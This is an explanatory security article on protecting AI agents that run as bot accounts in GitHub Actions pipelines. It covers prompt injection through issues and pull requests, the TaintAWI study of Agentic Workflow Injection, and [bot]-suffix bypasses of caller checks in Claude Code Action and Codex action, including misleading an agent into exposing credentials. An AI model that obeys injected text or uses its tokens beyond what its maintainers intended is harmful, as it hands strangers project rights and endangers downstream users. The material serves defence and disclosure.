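# Securing AI agents that run as bot accounts in build pipelines

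## How a pipeline agent gets its identity and its powers

Most software projects keep their code in a shared repository and use an automated system, called a pipeline, to build, test, review and release the software when something happens in the repository. Programmers call this practice continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD). A pipeline agent is a language model with tools that runs inside a pipeline. An event in the repository starts the agent, and nobody approves its individual steps. Depending on its settings, it can edit files, run shell commands, apply labels or post comments. Projects use these agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes, fix failing tests and keep documentation current.

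The agent works under a bot account, a non-human identity with its own rights in the project. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, because anyone with a free account can file a bug report on most public repositories. An outsider who steers the agent through that text can use rights that no maintainer gave them, and securing a pipeline agent mostly means preventing this.

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting site GitHub, where these agents are now common. In *GitInject*, a study of attacks on live pipelines, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) used code search in September 2026 to count workflow files, which set up automated jobs. They found about 30,300 that use Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that use OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 that use Google's Gemini CLI, so the same mistake could be repeated in tens of thousands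 of files. An earlier, undated count by the cloud-security company Wiz, in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, found over 12,000 public workflows for Claude and over 1,000 for Gemini. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, gathered 13,392 workflows of this kind from 10,792 repositories. The three searches used different methods, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate, and a code search doesn't show how often a workflow runs, if at all.

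### One run, from issue to reply

Suppose the maintainers of a public repository want an agent to answer new issues, which are discussion pages attached to the repository, usually bug reports or requests. The maintainers write a workflow, a file in the repository that lists which events start which jobs and what permissions those jobs have. The event that starts a workflow is its trigger, which here is the opening of an issue.

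An outsider with no rights in the project opens an issue. GitHub records the outsider's account as the actor, the account that caused the event, and attaches the issue's title and body to the event as data. It then finds the workflow that lists this event as a trigger and assigns each of the workflow's jobs to a runner, a machine that executes the job's steps in order. Some steps are commands that the maintainers wrote out in full. Others run reusable components that GitHub calls actions, such as Claude Code Action.

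The job also needs a credential to do more in the repository than any visitor can. GitHub creates one for every job, called GITHUB_TOKEN (the workflow token, for short). It works only in the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes or the token reaches its maximum lifetime, whichever comes first.

Next, in the agent's step, the action starts a harness, the software that approves and executes the model's tool calls and publishes its output. The harness combines the maintainers' instructions from the workflow with the outsider's issue title and body into a prompt, which the model receives as one text. When the model outputs a tool call, the harness checks it against its settings and, if they allow it, executes it with whatever credentials the job has. The harness then posts the model's answer on the issue as a comment from github-actions[bot], the account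 that the workflow token belongs to.

Wang and colleagues take their main example from an even simpler workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository. When anyone opens an issue, even a stranger, a first job passes the title and body to the Codex agent and asks for a list of suitable labels. A second job applies them with an ordinary command-line tool, and no person reviews the text or the labels first.

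In these runs, a stranger has started a machine, run up a small bill with a model provider, and caused an account with rights in the project to publish or change something, even though everything worked as its makers intended.

### Three identities

A pipeline run involves three roles, which a surprising number of security checks conflate. The actor causes the event, the author writes the text that the agent processes, and the bot account supplies the rights that the job uses. The distinction hardly matters when a maintainer opens an issue in their own project and the agent answers it, because the actor and author are the same person and the bot does little to the repository that this person could not have done by hand. It matters once outsiders and other automation are involved, because different parties can then fill these roles.

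| What happens | Actor | Author of the text | Whose rights the job spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer opens an issue and the agent replies | Maintainer | Maintainer | The project's bot, with rights much like the maintainer's own |
| An outsider opens an issue and the agent replies | Outsider | Outsider | The project's bot, with rights that the outsider lacks |
| A maintainer asks the agent to review an outsider's code | Maintainer | Outsider | The project's bot |
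| A formatting bot updates an outsider's proposed change, which starts a review by the agent | Formatting bot | Mostly the outsider | The project's bot |

The last case is a problem for a maintainer who tries to keep strangers away from the agent by having the workflow look up the actor and proceed only if the name is trusted. The formatting bot passes this check, although nearly every line the agent is about to read came from the stranger. SonarSource, which makes code-analysis tools, warns against using the actor field this way because the field contains the name of whoever triggered the event, so an outsider can pass the check by getting a trusted bot to make the triggering change.

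The person who re-runs a failed GitHub workflow may not be the one who started it. GitHub used to give the re-run the privileges of the person who requested it. According to GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022), a re-run now has the privileges of the initial run's actor, and a separate field, triggering_actor, names whoever requested the re-run. A maintainer who re-runs a stranger's failed job therefore does not give that job a maintainer's privileges. A workflow author can undo this protection by checking not actor but triggering_actor, which contains the maintainer's name.

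### Where the bot's rights come from

A GitHub App is an integration that a developer registers with GitHub and that then has its own bot account, with a name ending in [bot]. Anyone can register an app, but it gets rights in a repository only when somebody with authority there installs it and grants it a set of permissions. The app then acts with an installation token that carries those permissions. When a project turns on GitHub Actions, GitHub automatically installs an app of its own, and the workflow token is that app's installation token.

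Projects often find the workflow token too limited, for instance because the agent must act in a second repository or post under its own name. They then register an app, install it and store its private key among the repository's secrets, the encrypted values that GitHub hands to a job on request. During the run, an action from GitHub exchanges the key for an installation token that lasts one hour. This token needs more attention from a security reviewer than the workflow token does, because its access depends on choices somebody made when installing the app, perhaps years ago and perhaps for a whole organisation. Those choices are not recorded in the workflow file, where a reviewer would look.

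An app can be registered without being installed in a repository, and its [bot] suffix looks official either way. Wiz points out that such an app can still open issues there, as a human stranger can. The actor of an event may therefore be a bot that belongs to the project, to GitHub, or to somebody who has just registered it, and some agent actions have failed to distinguish between these.

### Forks and the two pull request triggers

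Outsiders contribute code as well as issues. They cannot write to the project's repository, so they copy it to their own account (a fork), change the copy, and open a pull request, asking the maintainers to merge the changes. Maintainers want to test the changes before merging them, so the pipeline has to run a stranger's unreviewed code. GitHub offers two triggers for this, and their names are easy to confuse.

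Under pull_request, the pipeline uses the version of the workflow file that would result from the merge. If the pull request comes from a fork, an outsider controls that version and can rewrite the workflow to run any code they like. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes the safeguards that leave a hostile contributor very little to steal. The job gets a read-only workflow token and no other secrets, and in some cases it can't start until a maintainer approves the run.

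Under pull_request_target, the pipeline uses the workflow file from the project's default branch, which an outsider cannot change. Because the maintainers wrote everything that executes, GitHub gives the job the project's workflow token and access to its secrets, as it would for a change pushed by a collaborator. This suits automation that acts on a stranger's pull request, such as labeling it or attaching a test result. It is safe only if the job doesn't run the fork's code. Many maintainers wanted to run tests with access to the secrets, so they had the job fetch and build the contributor's version, which runs the stranger's code next to the project's secrets. Security practitioners call this a pwn request, and GitHub identifies it as the root cause of multiple supply-chain compromises, attacks that reach users through software they already trust.

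Using an agent pushes maintainers towards pull_request_target, the riskier trigger. The agent usually needs a secret key for the model provider's service, and a pull request from a fork gets no secrets under pull_request. Isbarov and colleagues therefore call pull_request_target the natural configuration for a project that wants fully automated review of outside contributions.

Pull requests from a branch inside the same repository get the usual token and secrets even under pull_request, because whoever made the branch already had write access. Bots are an exception, according to the documentation of RunsOn, a company that sells runners. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating a project's dependencies, works on branches inside the repository, but its pull_request runs get a read-only token and only the separate set of secrets that maintainers have assigned to Dependabot. Since June 2026, when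 a workflow opens or updates a pull request with its workflow token, the resulting pull_request runs also wait until a person with write access approves them.

GitHub has also begun to restrict pull_request_target. GitHub (2026) changed its standard checkout action, the step that copies code onto the runner, to refuse the common ways of fetching a fork's code under this trigger. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the trigger will stop working in public repositories from 2 December 2026 unless the maintainers have set a policy that allows it. It will keep working by default in private and internal repositories. GitHub postponed the change from 2 November and scheduled two-hour trial blocks on 9 and 16 November so that maintainers could see what would break.

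Neither change applies to workflows that start from an issue, as the agent in the earlier example did. Like pull_request_target workflows, those triggered by a new issue or a comment run with the project's token and can use its secrets. GitHub's guide warns that a comment-triggered workflow that fetches and runs a fork's code is open to the same attack.

### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than GitHub. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into code a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in its own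 file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

SYSX also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

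A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. For example, a compiler that had the right to write to a billing file did so for a user who had no such right.

The paper is still worth reading for Hardy's failed search for the faulty line of code. The compiler code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer finished it, and became wrong only later, when somebody granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. A better check on file names didn't look promising either, because banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, while banning writes to the billing file would have left every other sensitive file exposed, including those not yet created. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from its own licence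 and some from the user who ran it, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given write.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user would not have one.

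A pipeline agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense, but in one respect it is in a worse position than the compiler. Tymshare's customer had some authority, and a better system could have limited the compiler to it. An outsider who opens an issue has no authority to which the agent could be limited. The whole job runs on the project's token, so the agent acts with the same rights whether it is following the maintainers' instructions or a suggestion in the issue. Those rights are also far coarser than a capability. A workflow token that can write to issues can write to every issue in the repository, including the ones the outsider had nothing to do with.

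Hardy's point about timing also applies here. An agent that summarises issues with a read-only token and no way to publish anything is close to harmless. If somebody later gives it permission to edit code, or adds a publishing key to the same job, the unchanged prompt becomes a security hole. Changes to an agent's permissions therefore deserve closer review than changes to its instructions.

### Why an agent is easier to misdirect than a script

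Build pipelines had confused deputy problems before they used language models. For example, a script might copy an issue's title into a shell command. If the title contains characters that the shell treats as code, whoever opened the issue can change what the command does. But the outsider has to get the syntax right, and the fix is mechanical. The maintainer passes the title to the script as a plain value, so the shell never parses it, whatever it contains.

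An agent is used because it can read the title for its meaning. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. The text needs no special characters. Isbarov and colleagues trace the weakness to the model's context window, the single stretch of text from which it works. They explain that this window holds both the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's words, and that whether the model follows a passage depends on what it says, not who wrote it. Wang and colleagues write that an attack on an agent needs only semantic influence, whereas an attack on a script needs syntactic control over an interpreter. In the labelling workflow, a sentence in the issue that looks like a new rule from the maintainers could change which labels the agent picks, even if all the quoting in the workflow file is correct.

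GitHub's condition for using pull_request_target safely, that the job may inspect a fork's code as data but must never execute it, is sound for scripts but less reliable for agents. The line between inspecting and executing is clear enough for a conventional program, but an agent with a shell and a token can be led to execute commands just by inspecting the data. A workflow can therefore follow GitHub's condition, never build the contributor's code, and still give the contributor some influence over a job that has access to the project's secrets.

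How much a stranger's text influences the agent depends on the model. In live runs, Isbarov and colleagues found that newer models refuse many instructions they come across in issues and pull requests. But a model that tends to refuse the wordings tried so far may still follow a new one. Wiz recommends assuming that whoever controls the input will eventually succeed with an injection. A maintainer who assumes this can limit who is able to put text in front of the agent and what the agent's account can do after an injection succeeds.

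## List what outsiders can start and what each agent can do

To set those limits, a maintainer needs a list of every workflow that calls a language model. On GitHub, workflow files are in `.github/workflows`. The maintainer can search them for the names of agent actions and for shell commands that start a model's command-line tool directly. The search should include workflows that only ask a model for text, such as a one-sentence summary of an issue, because most of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues confirmed were in such workflows. Some review services run as GitHub Apps on their vendor's servers and have no workflow file, so the maintainer should also check the repository's installed apps.

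For each workflow, the maintainer records:

- who can trigger it
- whose text reaches the prompt
- which tools and credentials the agent and its job hold
- where the output goes

A workflow with several triggers needs an entry for each, because an outsider may be able to use only some of them.

The first two entries need separate answers because the person who starts a run may not have written what the agent reads. The OpenWrt project, which develops an operating system for routers, has a *Claude Code Review* workflow that starts when somebody comments on a pull request with a trigger word. It proceeds only if GitHub lists the commenter as an owner, a member of the organisation or a collaborator. An outsider therefore can't start this agent but may well have written the change it reviews, and the job holds a model key and can write to pull requests. A scheduled workflow starts at a set time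 without anyone triggering it, and may then read every issue that strangers have opened since the last run.

Some of the outsiders' text that an agent reads never appears in the workflow file. OpenAI's *Security*, the guidance for its Codex action, mentions commit messages, screenshots, hidden comments in pull request descriptions, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which the agent may read from the contributor's version of the code. Other workflows give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text. Wang and colleagues recommend this as safer than pasting the issue into the maintainers' instructions, but the outsider's words still reach the model, so they belong in the inventory.

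The credentials include the workflow token with its permissions, the secrets passed to the job, any app's installation token, and any credentials that earlier steps leave in files on the runner. Wiz notes that login steps for cloud services often write credentials to disk, where an agent that can read files may find them. The model key is also a credential, and OpenAI warns that if a project lets anyone start its agent, strangers may use up the project's quota on their own work.

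### Two paths from a stranger's text to the repository

Wang and colleagues describe a reusable action by four properties, which correspond closely to the entries above:

- **Agentic capability:** whether the model can do more than return text, for example edit files, run commands or apply labels.
- **Prompt configurability:** whether a workflow author can put text into the model's instructions, and through which inputs or files.
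- **Access control:** whether the action itself restricts who can cause the model to run.
- **Output exposure:** whether later steps can use what the model produced.

A workflow has a flaw called Agentic Workflow Injection when it lets untrusted text from a GitHub event reach a model's prompt and then influence what the agent or the rest of the workflow does with the workflow's authority. The flaw has two patterns. In Prompt-to-Agent, the text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent may misuse them. In Prompt-to-Script, the text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script later acts on that answer.

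OpenAI's workflow for labelling Codex issues contains both paths. Codex action normally runs only for people with write access, but this workflow sets the list of allowed users to a wildcard, so strangers can start it. Putting the issue's text into the prompt opens the Prompt-to-Agent path, because Codex has tools it could use during the run. The second job completes the Prompt-to-Script path by applying the labels from Codex's final message.

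An outsider can cause harm through the agent's tools or through the labels it returns, and the two paths need different fixes. Removing all of the agent's tools would not stop the labelling script from applying whatever labels the model returned. Checking the labels against a fixed list would make the script safer, but the agent could still misuse its tools before it answered. An inventory that omits either the tools or the outputs misses one of the paths.

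### Why 21 actions out of 1,033 matters

To find out how common these properties are, Wang and colleagues collected 1,027 records from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's Marketplace, a public catalogue of actions. Keyword searches added eight more, including Codex action. Of these 1,035 repositories, 1,033 had a metadata file that they could analyse. They used a language model to fill in the four properties on a fixed form from each action's metadata, documentation and source files. Two of the researchers checked a random 100 of these records by hand and agreed with the model's answers on 95.9% of the fields. They also reviewed the most widely used actions in full by hand.

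Of the 1,033 actions, 160 were classed as agentic and 572 as plain model calls that return text. The other 301 did not use a language model, despite their category. In total, 453 actions had a prompt input, 371 had a model-written output, and only 21 offered an explicit check on who was calling them.

That is 2% of the total, which understates the share because the total includes actions without a model. Even if all 21 were among the 453 actions with a prompt input, they would be fewer than 5% of those. The share is higher when counted by workflow. Claude Code Action and Codex action both have a caller check, and Wang and colleagues found them in 5,212 and 492 workflows respectively, together more than two fifths of the workflows they studied.

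The small number matters because workflow authors seldom add their own check. The researchers found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a model and then something sensitive. In 335 of these, a check in the action kept outsiders out. Only 56 had an effective check written into the workflow, and 29 of those were already covered by the action, so most workflows whose action lacked a check had no effective access control at all.

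### How TaintAWI follows the text

Wang and colleagues found these flows with TaintAWI, a tool they built to examine workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and traces where it can go.

The tool first needs lists of sources, sinks and guards. Sources are values that an outsider controls, such as issue titles, comments, branch names and commit messages. Sinks are places where those values could do harm, namely the prompt inputs of agentic actions and commands that make changes, such as editing an issue or pushing code. Guards are conditions that keep outsiders from reaching the model, such as an allowlist of users or a maintainer's approval. Telling the model to ignore prompt injection does not count as a guard, because the same model has to interpret that instruction alongside the hostile text.

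TaintAWI then converts each workflow file into a structured description of its triggers, jobs and steps, and builds a graph from it. The nodes are values and the places where something executes. One set of edges shows what can run after what, and another shows where data can flow, including from one job to the next. Each node is either tainted or not, and five rules decide which:

1. Every value on the list of sources starts out tainted.
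2. If data can flow from a tainted node to another node, that node becomes tainted.
3. If a tainted value reaches the prompt input of an agentic action, the tool records a Prompt-to-Agent path.
4. If a tainted value reaches the prompt of any action that calls a model, all the outputs the model wrote become tainted.
5. If one of those outputs flows into a command or other operation that can change something, the tool records a Prompt-to-Script path.

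Under the fourth rule, TaintAWI treats a model's answer as tainted if a stranger's text reaches the prompt. Ordinary taint analysis follows copies of data, so it can miss an answer that gives the stranger what they wanted without repeating their words. With this rule switched off, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 confirmed cases, and no Prompt-to-Script cases.

Finally, the tool discards paths that an effective guard closes to outsiders. A guard set to a wildcard doesn't count as effective. This step reduced the reported workflows from 881 to 519. In the labelling example, the taint passes from the issue to the prompt, then to Codex's final message, and then through the first job's output to the command that edits the issue. No guard blocks it because of the wildcard.

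Analyzing all 13,392 workflows took a little over 12 minutes on one server, an average of about 0.05 seconds per workflow, so a project could run this kind of check on every change to its workflow files.

### What the researchers confirmed

Of the 519 reports, Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 as exploitable and rejected 23 as false alarms. Others had already reported 153 of the confirmed cases, which were still unfixed, and 343 were previously unknown. The confirmed cases came from 440 repositories.

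The researchers counted a workflow as "exploitable" if their manual review of the report found that an outsider's text could reach the sink. They assumed the outsider could open issues, comment or submit pull requests, but couldn't change workflow files, settings, protected branches or secrets. In a confirmed case, only the model's judgement stops that outsider from using the workflow's powers. Confirmation doesn't mean that the model would have obeyed the text, and the researchers don't describe attacking each workflow. They also acknowledge that a path may be hard to use in practice, for instance because a secret is missing or the workflow always fails.

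Many of the repositories were also small. The researchers prioritized disclosing the 187 new cases in repositories that had at least one star, GitHub's form of bookmark, or one successful workflow run. The other 156 had neither. In 102 of the 187 cases, the researchers found no private way to report a vulnerability, so they asked the maintainers to set one up and withheld the details. They formally reported the other 85. By the time of writing, they had received 26 responses, and in 24 of these cases the maintainers had accepted or fixed the problem. Some affected projects were large, such as the firmware of the Meshtastic radio network and a mobile security guide from the OWASP foundation.

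Of the 496 confirmed cases, 429 began with the title or body of an issue. Prompt-to-Script occurred in 419 and Prompt-to-Agent in 103, with 26 workflows containing both. The possible effects included writes to GitHub, such as labels, comments and edits, in 391 cases, and running a shell command or another tool in 307.

Comparing the confirmed cases with the number of workflows that use each action shows how much depends on the caller check:

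| Action | Built-in caller check | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Part of this difference follows from the method, since TaintAWI treats a workflow as safe if a check is in force. The figures for Claude Code Action and Codex action are low because few workflow authors switch off the check when it is on by default. The figure for ai-inference, which only returns text unless a maintainer connects tools to it, also reflects copying of a template that GitHub once published. The template used this action to summarise new issues and placed the model's answer directly inside a shell command. GitHub corrected it in late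 February 2026 by passing the answer as a plain value, but 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports concerned copies of the old version.

In Google's official example for sorting issues on a schedule, the model returned an issue number and the labels to apply. The script checked the labels, but not whether the number belonged to one of the issues it had asked the model to sort, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. More than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant. Google has since corrected its version, but the correction doesn't carry over to existing copies. A maintainer taking an inventory should therefore note where each workflow came from and compare it with the current original.

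### What the precision figure leaves out

The people who built the tool judged 496 of its 519 reports to be correct, a precision of 95.6%. Precision doesn't measure how many vulnerable workflows the tool missed, and nobody has a complete list of those to check it against.

To estimate some of what TaintAWI missed, Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same workflows. They reviewed 400 reports that TaintAWI had not made, 100 from each scanner, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. The four scanners raised roughly 5,800 alerts outside the confirmed cases, an unknown number of which overlap. If the rate in the sample held throughout, TaintAWI would have missed between a few dozen and about 200 cases that another scanner caught. The sample doesn't cover cases that all five tools missed.

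The study probably missed some vulnerable workflows. It covers only public workflows that call one of the catalogued actions, so it excludes projects that start a model only from a shell command. A static tool also can't easily follow text that the agent fetches during a run. Finally, TaintAWI accepts bot allowlists as guards, but Wiz found that outsiders could get past some of them.

The other scanners found only 66 to 78 of the 496 confirmed cases, but TaintAWI was the tool that originally found all 496, and they included hundreds of Prompt-to-Script cases that the others had no rules for. The gap is much smaller on the 103 Prompt-to-Agent cases. A maintainer can reasonably use any of these tools to find rows for the inventory, but a clean result from one doesn't show that the inventory is complete.

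### Which actions leave the check to the workflow

Wiz names five actions that had no built-in permission check when it examined them: GitHub's ai-inference, Google's run-gemini-cli, Anthropic's claude-code-security-review, Qodo's pr-agent and CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer. Anyone who can cause the event that triggers one of these actions can start the model unless the workflow prevents it.

Wiz also lists the triggers anyone can set off: `pull_request_target`, `pull_request_review_comment`, `issues`, `issue_comment`, `discussion`, `discussion_comment`, and `pull_request` from a fork, which gives no access to secrets. GitHub's planned default block covers only `pull_request_target`.

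An agent's tools determine what a successful injection could do. Wiz compared the defaults of the four actions it studied most closely. In the table, MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools.

| Action | Write files | Run shell commands | Push code | Create pull requests | Fork repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | Git only | Yes | Through MCP | Through MCP |
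| Codex action | In the workspace | In a sandbox | Limited | No | No |
| run-gemini-cli | Yes | Limited | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ai-inference | No | No | No | Through MCP | Through MCP |

These are defaults, so the inventory should record what the workflow actually enables. The table also covers only what the model can do directly. Because scripts acted on its answers, ai-inference accounts for most of the confirmed cases in the TaintAWI study, even though it looks the safest of the four in the table.

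OpenAI and Anthropic already limited their actions to people with write access by default. OpenAI has since narrowed its settings for bot exceptions, and Anthropic's *Security* page for Claude Code Action now warns that the action doesn't check an allowed bot's permissions.

Google has published advice but still leaves workflow authors to check who caused a run. The advice arrived with version 0.1.22 in April, according to the release notes in Google's *Run Gemini CLI* (2026). Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* asks maintainers to decide whether a workflow handles trusted or untrusted data. For untrusted data, it recommends minimal permissions, a short list of tools, and reviews that a maintainer starts deliberately. In either case, the author sets the same variable to declare the workspace trusted, and setting it doesn't test who caused the run. The related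 fixes in Gemini CLI, described in OSV's security advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, also concern which folders and tools the agent may use.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues still found no caller check in run-gemini-cli or ai-inference. Maintainers should assume the other actions on Wiz's list also lack one unless the documentation for the installed version describes it.

A workflow can supply the missing check. Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, puts a condition on run-gemini-cli that excludes pull requests from forks and accepts comments only from owners, members and collaborators. In June, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of a control that works for any action and lets administrators list who may trigger workflows and by which events. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, the platform applies these rules before a run starts, so editing the workflow file doesn't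 get around them. The control was still in preview in August, when TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* recommended testing it in evaluate mode. Such a test can also reveal accounts and events missing from a hand-made inventory. Neither Flutter's condition nor GitHub's control does much to protect an agent that is meant to answer strangers, because both would have to let strangers trigger it.

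### A filled-in inventory

Fernlog is an invented public repository for a library that reads log files. Its maintainers use a triage agent for new issues, a review agent for pull requests, and a release job in which a model writes the release notes. Their inventory looks like this:

| | Triage agent | Review agent | Release job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A new issue | Under `pull_request_target`, a maintainer adds the label `ai-review`, or a dependency bot updates a pull request | A new version tag |
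| **Who can start it** | Anyone; the maintainers switched off the action's caller check | Maintainers and the dependency bot, which is on an allowlist | Any person or app that can write to the code |
| **Whose text reaches the model** | The issue's author | The contributor, through code, descriptions and commit messages | Everyone whose merged pull requests are in the release |
| **Tools** | Reads files and runs the project's tests | Reads files and runs shell commands | None; the model returns text |
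| **Credentials** | Model key and a read-only workflow token; a separate job can write to issues | Model key and an installation token for `fernlog-helper[bot]`, which can write to code and pull requests | Model key, a workflow token that can write to code, and the key for publishing the package |
| **Where the output goes** | The separate job applies labels and posts a reply; the run also saves a cache of dependencies | The app posts a review and can push small fixes | A script puts the notes on the release page in the same job that publishes the package; the job restores the dependency cache |
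| **Possible paths** | Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script | Prompt-to-Agent | Prompt-to-Script |

Microsoft recommends checking workflows like these against the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, a workflow should never have all three of these: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside. Fernlog's three workflows all fail this test. Most useful triage agents would too, because they read strangers' issues, need a model key and post a reply. So the maintainers also have to ask how much damage each failure could do.

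The release job comes first, although no outsider can start it, because a mistake there could affect everyone who installs Fernlog. An outsider's text reaches the model only after their pull request is merged, but the model's answer then goes to a script that runs in the same job as the publishing key. The maintainers can fix this with little work by generating the release notes in a separate job without the key and reading them before the release goes out.

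The review agent needs attention next because of its app's permissions. Suppose the maintainers gave `fernlog-helper[bot]` write access to the code two years ago, when it only corrected formatting. As a reviewer, it needs to post comments but not push commits. Write access also lets the app create a version tag, so someone who misdirected the review agent might be able to start a release. Reading across the table shows this risk, which neither workflow file would reveal on its own.

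The triage agent is the easiest for a stranger to reach, but its direct powers are the smallest. Its purpose is to read strangers' text, so the maintainers can't secure it by restricting who may open an issue. They can consider whether it needs to run tests and whether the release job should have access to its cache.

Fernlog's maintainers keep the table in the repository and update it in the same pull request as any change to a workflow. App permissions and organisation-wide secrets can change without a pull request, so the maintainers date those entries and recheck them before each major release.

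## Check which bot is asking

Fernlog's review agent starts when a dependency bot updates a pull request, because the maintainers put that bot on an allowlist. Many projects make an exception like this, since bots open many of the pull requests that maintainers want an agent to review. The check behind the exception has to settle three things about the account that triggered the run:

- Is it a bot?
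- Is it installed in this repository, with rights that justify letting it start the agent?
- Is it the particular bot that the maintainers meant?

A name ending in `[bot]` shows that an account is a bot, but not what it is allowed to do in the project, because anyone can register an app and get such a name. Until January 2026, Claude Code Action treated any account with this ending as trusted.

### The suffix check in Claude Code Action

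By default, Claude Code Action was supposed to run only for people with write access to the repository. *Poisoning Claude Code*, by RyotaK (2026) of the security company GMO Flatt Security, described a way around this rule. The function that enforced it approved any actor whose name ended in `[bot]` without looking up the actor's permissions. For all other actors, it looked up the permission level and accepted those with write or administrator access.

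The function never checked whether anyone had installed the app in the repository. RyotaK concedes that this shortcut seems reasonable at first glance, because administrators usually install the apps that act in their repositories and presumably trust them. But an app needs only an installation token to open an issue or a pull request on a public repository, and the token can come from a different repository, such as one that belongs to the app's developer. A stranger could therefore write an issue, have their own app open it, and pass a check meant for people with write access.

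The action's default permissions made this serious. Unless a workflow supplied another token, the agent had the permissions of Anthropic's Claude GitHub App, which could write to code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files. An attacker still had to mislead the model, which RyotaK did in his tests. He found that a misled agent could expose credentials that the attacker could exchange for the app's token. Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have changed code that other projects download and run. The Hacker News reported no public sign that anyone had used this attack against a live target.

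### Why only one mode had a second check

Claude Code Action has two modes. In tag mode, which Anthropic now calls interactive mode, the agent starts when someone writes `@claude` in an issue, comment or review. In agent mode, now called automation mode, the workflow supplies the prompt and the agent starts without a mention.

Both modes used the function with the shortcut. Tag mode also ran a second function, which looked up the actor's account type on GitHub and rejected anything other than an ordinary user. A stranger's app passed the write check in both modes, but only tag mode then rejected it, because agent mode lacked this account-type check.

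The human check seems to have begun as a way to prevent loops in which bots trigger the agent, not as a defence against strangers. A comment in the fix's code and Anthropic's documentation both give this reason. Loops are an obvious hazard for an agent that both answers and posts comments, which may be why only tag mode had the check. A developer who thought of it as loop prevention could easily have left it out of agent mode without noticing that it also kept out strangers' apps. Maintainers who write their own conditions can avoid this mistake by noting beside each one which accounts it is meant to exclude.

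RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by adding the human check to agent mode. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities he reported at 7.8 out of 10, which is high severity under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Several more rounds of bypasses and repairs followed between February and April. On 1 June he published his account, which lists version 1.0.94 as the release that contains the fixes. A workflow pinned to an older release doesn't get them, so the inventory should record each agent action's version as well as its settings.

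The fix blocks unlisted bots but doesn't check an app's permissions in the repository. A bot that the maintainers list as an exception can therefore start the agent even if it has no permissions there.

### The same shortcut in Codex action

Wiz found almost the same line of code in OpenAI's Codex action, where it took effect only if a workflow author had turned on the `allow-bots` setting. According to the action's October 2025 readme, OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, this setting let GitHub Apps and bot accounts bypass the write-access check and defaulted to false. An author who turned it on for one familiar bot also let in every other app that could trigger the workflow.

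Wiz and RyotaK seem to disagree about how exposed Claude Code Action was because their accounts fit different modes and dates. RyotaK writes that any app could start the agent under the default settings, which was true of agent mode before 16 January, when the gate had only one stage. Wiz writes that a workflow author first had to relax those settings, for instance by setting `allowed_bots` to an asterisk, which admits all bots. Wiz describes the shortcut as part of a two-stage gate, which is accurate for tag mode and for agent mode after the fix.

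A project that tests Linux kernel patches inadvertently provided some evidence for RyotaK's account. Its AI review workflows broke after the change, and on 19 January one of its developers added the missing `allowed_bots` entry. The developer explained in a commit message, linked from Anthropic's *fix* (2026), that the project had unknowingly relied on the bug, which had let unlisted bots start the agent.

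Taken together, the accounts give the following answers to whether an app unknown to the project could start the agent on a public repository:

| Action and mode | Setting | Before the vendor's repair | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action, tag mode | Default | No | No |
| Claude Code Action, agent mode | Default | Yes | No |
| Claude Code Action, either mode | `allowed_bots: "*"` | Yes | Yes |
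| Codex action | Default | No | No |
| Codex action | `allow-bots: true` | Yes | No, only `github-actions[bot]` |

Wiz reported the cases in the last two rows with a "Yes" before the repair, and the two vendors dealt with them differently. OpenAI changed the action so that `allow-bots` covers only GitHub's own `github-actions[bot]`, and a new setting, `allow-bot-users`, lists any other allowed bots by name. OpenAI also stopped trusting Dependabot automatically, because an outsider can get a genuine bot to act on their behalf. Anthropic kept the asterisk and changed its documentation to warn that a bot it admits may have no rights in the repository.

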